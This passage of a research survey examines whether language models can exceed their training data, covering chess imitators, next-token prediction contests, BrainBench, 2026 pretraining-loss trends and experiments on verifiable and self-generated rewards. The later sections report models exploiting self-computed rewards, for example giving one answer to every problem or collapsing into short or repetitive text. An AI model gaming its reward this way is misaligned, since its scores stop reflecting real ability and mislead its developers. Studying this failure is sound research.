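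Against other bots, however, the network's rating was only 2,299, while Stockfish had 2,713 at the setting that supplied the evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network's two ratings differ by almost 600 points: people resign lost positions that bots play out, bots may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. In either case, the network surpassed most people but not Stockfish. Measured against Stockfish, it meets none of the three standards, and Ruoss and colleagues say the method is unlikely to significantly outperform whatever supplies its evaluations.

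Stockfish's evaluations are also more informative than a record of moves. A position has about 30 legal moves, and the network learned how good each one was, whereas a game record shows only the move someone played. In a test with a smaller network, it solved 83 percent of puzzles when trained on the evaluations and 66 percent when trained only on Stockfish's preferred moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the larger amount of data the evaluations provide.

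Badanin rated both kinds of model on one scale by having each model play 1,000 games against Stockfish at the same setting. Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 are later versions of the models above. None of the models in the table searches through future moves.

| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | Human games | 23 million | 1,657 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | Human games | 51 million | 1,733 |
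| CHSM8 | Human games | 210 million | 1,837 |
| Allie 2.0 | Human games | 5.6 billion | 2,232 |
| Maia-3 | Human games | 79 million | 2,271 |
| DeepMind, small | Stockfish's evaluations | 9 million | 2,403 |
| DeepMind, large | Stockfish's evaluations | 270 million | 2,505 |
| DeepMind, medium | Stockfish's evaluations | 136 million | 2,584 |

DeepMind's smallest network outperforms every model in the table that was trained to imitate people, including one with about 600 times as many parameters. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, DeepMind's medium network outperforms its large one in this table, but Ruoss and colleagues found the opposite.

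*Chessformer* (2026), which is about a different model despite its name, also suggests that the teacher matters. Its models learned from a fixed set of games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, so they imitated an engine without playing games themselves. In early experiments, models reached almost the same strength whether the Leela network that generated the games was a transformer or an older type. This suggests that the teacher's strength matters far more than its type of network.

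## Text predictors measured against people

Researchers can compare a chess imitator's rating with the ratings of the players it learned from. Writing has no such scale, but people can compete with a language model at predicting text, the task it was trained on, and at a few other tasks where good predictions would be useful.

### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two contests using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people read random passages and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time on average, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people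 who made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

People may have struggled partly because many tokens are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. But this count also excluded many rare names, which models tend to know better than people do, so it isn't clear how much the fragments mattered.

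Language models are trained to give good probabilities rather than a single best guess, so the second contest estimated people's loss. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but they can say how likely one token is compared with another. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and someone thinks one wrong token is half as likely as the right one and the other is a quarter as likely. Their probability for the right token is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. For the full vocabulary, the researchers drew a few likely alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to stand in for all the other tokens. They estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people predict text worse than GPT-2 small does.

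This estimate is rough, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and the method heavily penalizes overconfidence. The estimate is still better than an older one that favored people, from a 2020 presentation that gave them a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a perplexity of 12 means that a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that the 2020 human figure came from fitting a curve to much weaker models and extending it far beyond the data.

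Even when people combine their guesses, they seem to predict text less accurately than language models. In an earlier experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues describe, a group of 50 people predicted 28 percent of the words in a podcast transcript, and GPT-2 predicted 36 percent.

Language models therefore passed people at their training task, predicting text, years ago, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that human ability doesn't limit how well a model can predict. But better prediction is weak evidence of useful skill, because GPT-2 predicted text better than people while writing much less coherently than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one reasonable one. A predictor also gains from learning details that don't affect writing quality, such as whether a website uses "percent" or "%".

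*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises two more objections: a model that predicts well may still plan badly, and its lead over people may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can. The contest also compares models with readers who guess the next word of, say, a legal brief, rather than with the lawyer who wrote it.

### Choosing the real result of an experiment

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is a more useful kind of prediction. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tests this with BrainBench, which pairs recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with versions altered to report a different result. Neuroscientists and language models had to pick the real abstract in each pair.

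A program calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer a question. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a later paper on the same test, one version has a perplexity of 1.459 and the other 2.173, so the first counts as the model's choice. The two versions are identical up to the first changed word, so any difference in perplexity comes from the altered result and the text after it. If an abstract says that researchers blocked a receptor needed for memory, for example, the version with "impaired recall" should have a lower perplexity than the one with "improved recall".

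The models were right 81 percent of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The models were more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity was large, much as people were when they were confident. A model that Luo and colleagues trained further on neuroscience papers did even better. Versions tuned for chat did worse than their base models, so the ability seems to come from predicting text rather than from chat tuning.

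A model could also choose correctly because it had seen the real abstract in training. To check for this, the researchers compared each model's perplexity on a text with how far a file-compression program could shrink it. If a model finds a passage much easier to predict than its compressibility suggests, it has probably memorized it, as models have with the Gettysburg Address. The BrainBench abstracts showed no sign of memorization. But the check is indirect, and a model might have read about a finding in different words, perhaps in an early draft or a conference summary.

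*Beyond Human-Like Processing* tested models trained on scientific text with the order reversed, and they also did very well. The probability of a method and a result together equals the probability of the method times that of the result given the method, or the probability of the result times that of the method given the result, so a model can judge how well the two fit together in either direction. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language. That makes the models less likely to be choosing the right result by reasoning from method to outcome, as a scientist might.

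BrainBench is some of the best evidence that a text predictor can learn things specialists don't know. The specialists had access to the same literature, but no one can keep the patterns of thousands of papers in mind. But choosing between two results is much easier than forecasting one from scratch, and thinking of an experiment worth running is harder still. An altered abstract may also read slightly less naturally than the original, which would raise its perplexity for reasons unrelated to neuroscience.

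More basically, the scoring method always takes the version the model rates as more probable as its answer, so the model will tend to be wrong when the true result is surprising. A model could score well on ordinary findings and miss the few that overturn what neuroscientists believe.

### Stopping the text in 1911

BrainBench tests models on findings slightly beyond what they have read. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing a much larger step by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

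By 1911, many of the ideas behind general relativity were available. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. That year Einstein used the link between gravity and acceleration to predict how much the Sun bends starlight, but he got only about half the value that his finished theory gives. To reach the full theory, a model would therefore have to combine ideas from different contributors and add something none of them had written down. It could check its work against the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity accounts for.

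Hassabis means this as a test of general intelligence. Testing imitation instead would require a base model and some way to get a theory from a program that only continues documents.

The training text would also have to exclude anything written after the cutoff. A reprint of an 1890 physics book might have a modern introduction that mentions Einstein, and a few such pages could reveal the answer. Far less text survives from before 1911 than is on the web today, so a model might also fail just because it had too little to learn from. With a more recent cutoff, developers can train a stronger model, but the discoveries left to test it on are usually smaller.

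### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses that show how prediction has improved across 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from inside the company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted the trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR now puts it at between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

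The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. These gains multiply from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the true text a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high. An improvement of this size would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

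A model with a lower loss on unseen code has learned more of the regularities in that code, but the loss doesn't show which ones. A model can lower its loss by predicting a programmer's favorite variable names or by working out what a function has to do, and only the second helps much in writing software.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

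| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 is mainly a better predictor, and it scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Better prediction and reward-based training both seem to raise ability, but only better prediction noticeably lowers the loss. All of these models were trained further after pretraining, so GPT-4.5's 10-point gain also depends on how well that later training brought out what it had learned.

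The same problem appears in the trend, since OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026 but the capability indexes compiled by METR and by the research group Epoch AI show no matching change. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, though Techkoll reports that they offer this only as a possible explanation. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different test data.

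Some of the break may come from how OpenAI measured its models. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026, but it wouldn't explain the rapid fall in loss afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

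If the acceleration is real, AI may have helped to cause it. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, but says AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that human work could account for the jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Fixing the old problems, applying the accumulated research and using already available computing power would produce a sudden drop. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

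AI systems that help design new models have probably had a lot of reward-based training. This complicates the use of OpenAI's losses as evidence about imitation, but how much depends on what the systems contributed. If one of them found a better network design, the new model would still learn only by matching text, so its low loss would show what prediction can achieve. But if they wrote some of the training text, such as programs that had passed tests, the new model would be imitating work that a verifier had already selected.

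## Training experiments that add an automatically checked reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only brings out abilities it had already learned by imitating text.

### How the training works

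A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes how it handles a problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
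3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, whether it was part of the key step or an unnecessary one.

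If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of G answers contains both kinds, if each answer is right with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

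For groups of eight, this is 90 percent when p is 0.25, about 8 percent when p is 0.01, and eight in a million when p is one in a million. Go avoids this problem because one side always wins when a program plays itself, so even two copies that move at random produce a signal.

A model can still learn to solve a problem it has never solved, because training on other problems changes the same network. Much of the dispute is about how much a model can improve this way.

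### A base model given only checked rewards

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of RLVR on a base model. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. A program compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with an answer key and ran its code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

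The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A majority vote over several of its answers to each problem scored 86.7 percent. Both results are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

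These scores show that checked rewards can turn a weak problem solver into a strong one without human solutions to copy at that stage, but not that its methods were new. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that this training allows the model to propose plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the good ones. Some of the improvement also came from letting the model reason at greater length. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

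### A proof checker as referee

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest thing in mathematics to a game engine. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A position is the state of an unfinished proof, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favors short proofs. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and learns from the results, but it estimates how much work remains instead of who will win.

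AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but AlphaProof needs a new starting position for each theorem, and people had written few problems in Lean. A language model therefore translated about one million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Even an inaccurate translation is useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove whatever statement results, and Lean checks whether it has succeeded.

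After this training, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. This suggests that the training let the network find proofs it previously couldn't, as well as find others faster.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original again. The table shows the share of problems solved, with computation measured in time on one of Google's AI chips. The Olympiad problems exclude geometry. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

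| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants can find proofs that more search would not. The table doesn't establish this, because the result in its last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems, so a much longer search might have closed some of the remaining gap.

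At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, far longer than contestants get. The combined score was higher than most contestants' scores but below the best, and the mathematics was well short of the research that AI systems produced in 2026.

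### Counting many attempts

Researchers test whether a reward adds ability by comparing a model's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the model's expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30 percent of the time and the harder one 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90 percent of the time and the harder one never. The average over the two problems is:

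| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | more than 99% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as good as the base model on the first attempt, but only half as good with 256 attempts. If real models show this pattern, the reward has made the model concentrate on solutions it could already find, much like what Huang and colleagues call sharpening. If the trained model stays ahead even with many attempts, it probably solves problems that the base model could not solve in practice.

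Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of math problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models trained with RLVR led on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results, though the models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions before RLVR.

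Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 other problems from the same source, it scored:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of those.

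Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR leaves a model bounded by its base model, but their results are slightly mixed. When they compared six training algorithms at k = 256, the trained models scored within about two points of the base model, and all six finished slightly ahead on one problem set, MATH500. That result is weak evidence against their conclusion, because the base model already solved 96 percent of the set.

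Imitation did better than reward in one comparison. A small model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. This suggests that copying a better teacher can add solutions that a model would practically never find alone. But the teacher had itself learned partly from checked rewards, so the result doesn't show that imitation could have achieved this without them.

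Their explanation is that RLVR has to start from what a model learned by imitation, because there are far more possible texts than moves in Go. Starting there makes the first rewards possible, as Patel argued, but it also means nearly every answer the model tries resembles what it already tends to write. They suggest better ways of exploring and longer interaction with an environment as possible remedies.

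### Evidence that the reward adds something

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve if developers run it long enough and control it carefully. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested a ProRL model on logic and reasoning puzzles and found partial support for this. On a few kinds of puzzle, including one about coloring graphs, the model solved problems that its starting model had not. On others, such as counting animals' legs, the trained model did better on the first attempt, but the starting model solved more problems given many attempts. Across six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models could still solve 93 to 99 percent of the problems that their starting models could, but they lost more problems than they gained.

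Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, designed an experiment to isolate the indirect route, in which practice on easy problems makes hard ones solvable. They invented four puzzle systems, including a coded form of navigation and a set of knitting instructions, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters on single-step problems only, then tested them on problems with two to five steps.

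Before training, the models failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of these problems at least 12.5 percent of the time, the threshold at which Wang and colleagues count a problem as solvable. The average success rate on those solvable problems was about 60 percent.

Their explanation is that a model's chance of solving a problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises its accuracy to 70 percent per step, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. So a model can start regularly solving problems it almost never solved before by getting better at steps it already knew.

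The example also shows how much the dispute depends on the number of attempts researchers allow. A model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has about a 27 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 2,000. By the standard of 2,000 attempts, the model already had the ability. For longer problems, no practical number of attempts would be enough. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in more than a third. It is correct in a sense to call the second model's ability "latent" in the first, but the first model would be of little practical use for solving the problem.

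The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously handled well, while Qwen declined only slightly.

The largest gains at high k come from Cai and colleagues, who combined checked rewards with a graded series of problems. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they first sampled 256 answers per training problem to sort the problems by difficulty. They then trained the model on 20 to 43 teacher-model solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, and finally ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

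This raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. Of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 previously solvable cases became unsolvable.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the reward. The study compares its method with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with models trained only on the teacher's solutions. Some starting scores also look too low. One model had been trained on reasoning from an updated DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 percent within 256 attempts. If its answers were hitting the length limit or breaking the required format, some of the improvement may have come from learning to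 finish within the limit and follow the format.

### Guesses, rare successes and leaked answers

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts, and 64 percent in 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that because they can rule out most of the range. A large number of attempts, k, therefore favors a model that guesses widely, which is more often the base model.

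To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 elementary problems. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for five of six, compared with four of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, although the samples are small.

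It is also difficult to decide what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues give an example of the base model's correct reasoning in which it finds how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. Its final method is valid, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. Code is a better test here because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code.

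No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If it fails 256 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 1.2 percent, but it could be 1 percent or zero. With unlimited attempts, even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce every proof. It is more useful to compare how rare solutions are before and after training, and results for a single value of k, the number of attempts, give only part of that comparison.

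Benchmarks may also leak into training data. If a base model was trained on a contest problem and its answer, it may reproduce the answer once in a few hundred attempts without being able to work it out. This would make the base model look more capable when allowed many attempts, and the reward look less important. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats such contamination as one of the main problems in this research. Invented puzzles largely avoid it, and some of the clearest gains appear on them. Many of the experiments use Qwen models, some of which improve even with random rewards, so results from that family alone need particular care.

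A higher score doesn't show that a model has learned a new way to reason. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off its written reasoning at different points and measured how much its answer changed. In 19 of the 40, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

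Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, so it relies on an external check. If only one of a base model's 256 answers is right, someone needs an answer key to find it. A person who asked the model a question with no known answer would get 256 conflicting answers and no way to choose. A solution is useful only if the model can produce it reliably or recognize it, so even if the reward only makes rare solutions common, it adds something that imitation alone has not.

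### Conditions for new ability

The clearest gains come from combining steps that a model can already do. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that solving one required the answer to the other, and tested them on chains of three, which were longer than any in training. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after ordinary RLVR. The largest, with 30 billion, averaged 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. These averages over eight attempts show that the skill carries over to longer problems, but not whether the base model could have solved them with hundreds of attempts.

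Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and arrange their calculations in ways they had not practiced. Some arrangements remained difficult even when they needed no more levels of calculation than others the models had mastered. Learning to combine known steps is therefore uneven, and knowing the steps doesn't ensure that a model can combine them.

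More training is not enough by itself. ProRL's gains followed long training, but in Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell steadily as training continued on the same 2,000 problems. They found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, helped a little, probably because a larger group is more likely to include a rare success.

Each of these methods needs the model to succeed at something first. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. When it doesn't, developers have to make the problem easier, reward partial success or show the model a solution.

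Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Q, a programming language used in finance, with little public code. Their starting model had already trained on Q but solved none of the 136 test problems. After training with rewards alone, including partial credit for passing some of the tests, 89 percent of its programs were valid Q, but only 5 percent solved the problem. In another run, they added worked examples to half of the prompts at first and reduced that share to zero by the end of training. That model solved 26 percent of the problems without examples.

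Worked examples and teacher solutions depend on someone already knowing how to solve similar problems, so they are less help with problems that nobody can solve. AlphaProof can learn from variants that no one has proved, because Lean can check its proofs. This helps only if some of the variants are easy enough for AlphaProof to solve and close enough to the original problem to be useful.

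## Training experiments in which a judgement replaces the check

Programs can check proofs and numerical answers, but not most of what people ask language models to write. Developers can replace the check with a judgement from the model itself, another model or a person. Experiments that do this test the ceiling argument fairly directly, because training continues without the external measure of success.

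### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the answer key with a vote. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The model trains on 32 of the answers with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used with rewards based on checked answers. The updated model then writes the answers for the next vote.

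If the most common answer is right, the rewards are identical to those from an answer key. But suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts the model answers 15 twice, 12 once, and seven different wrong numbers once each. The most common answer, 15, becomes the label, so the two 15s wrongly earn 1 and the 12 wrongly earns 0. The other seven answers correctly earn 0, so 70 percent of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way on the AIME 2024 contest, 37 percent of the first labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were.

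They give this as a reason why the method works on hard problems, but the 92 percent is weaker evidence for that than it seems. In the example, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each 15 has an advantage of 2 and every other answer, including the 12, has one of −0.5. Training on this problem therefore makes 15, the popular wrong answer, more likely and 12, the right answer, less likely. The gains must come from problems where the vote is right, or from habits that help on many problems.

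Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the test questions without the answers, and its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Other models gained less. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.6 to 10.0 percent on AIME 2024, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8 percent to zero.

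A model that only learned to give its own most common answers would do no better than the starting model's vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a vote over 1,024 answers from the starting 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 percent, while the trained model scored 68.1 percent with single answers. They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those the earlier paper gives for AMC, an easier contest. The method can beat the original vote because the labels improve as the model does, and because practice on one problem can help with another.

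Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average answer from a smaller Qwen model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training. Many of its early answers must have rambled, and some probably hit the 3,072-token limit before reaching a conclusion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the company's chat format, which the models had not been trained on. Experiments that use this format therefore start from an artificially low score. Training on the vote raised the smaller model's score by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

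### How agreement goes wrong

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a similar reward for longer, on separate training problems. With two of their three training sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well on new contests as it did after training with correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, the model's performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level it reached with correct answers, and then collapsed. The model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

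A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every question. If it always answers 1, every vote is unanimous and every answer gets the full reward. Self-play in Go doesn't have this loophole, because one side always loses.

A study by He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including the majority vote and several measures of confidence. They varied the main training settings, and almost every run improved and then declined. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

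They also prove a result about voting that follows the same logic as sharpening. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's answers to a problem match the vote. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new fraction would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the most common answer's share grows from 40 percent to 64 percent, then 83, then 93. Real training takes smaller steps, but as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its share approaches 100 percent whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 of the runs, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

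The theorem treats each problem separately, but in real training, learning from some problems can affect performance on others. In another experiment, the model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. It became more certain of the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other contests improved. The labels can't have taught it much mathematics, so the training probably strengthened general habits it already had, such as reasoning step by step to a definite answer.

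The number of problems also matters. With 600 training steps in every run, sets of up to 128 problems were stable and sets of 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model in which each problem has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem i is

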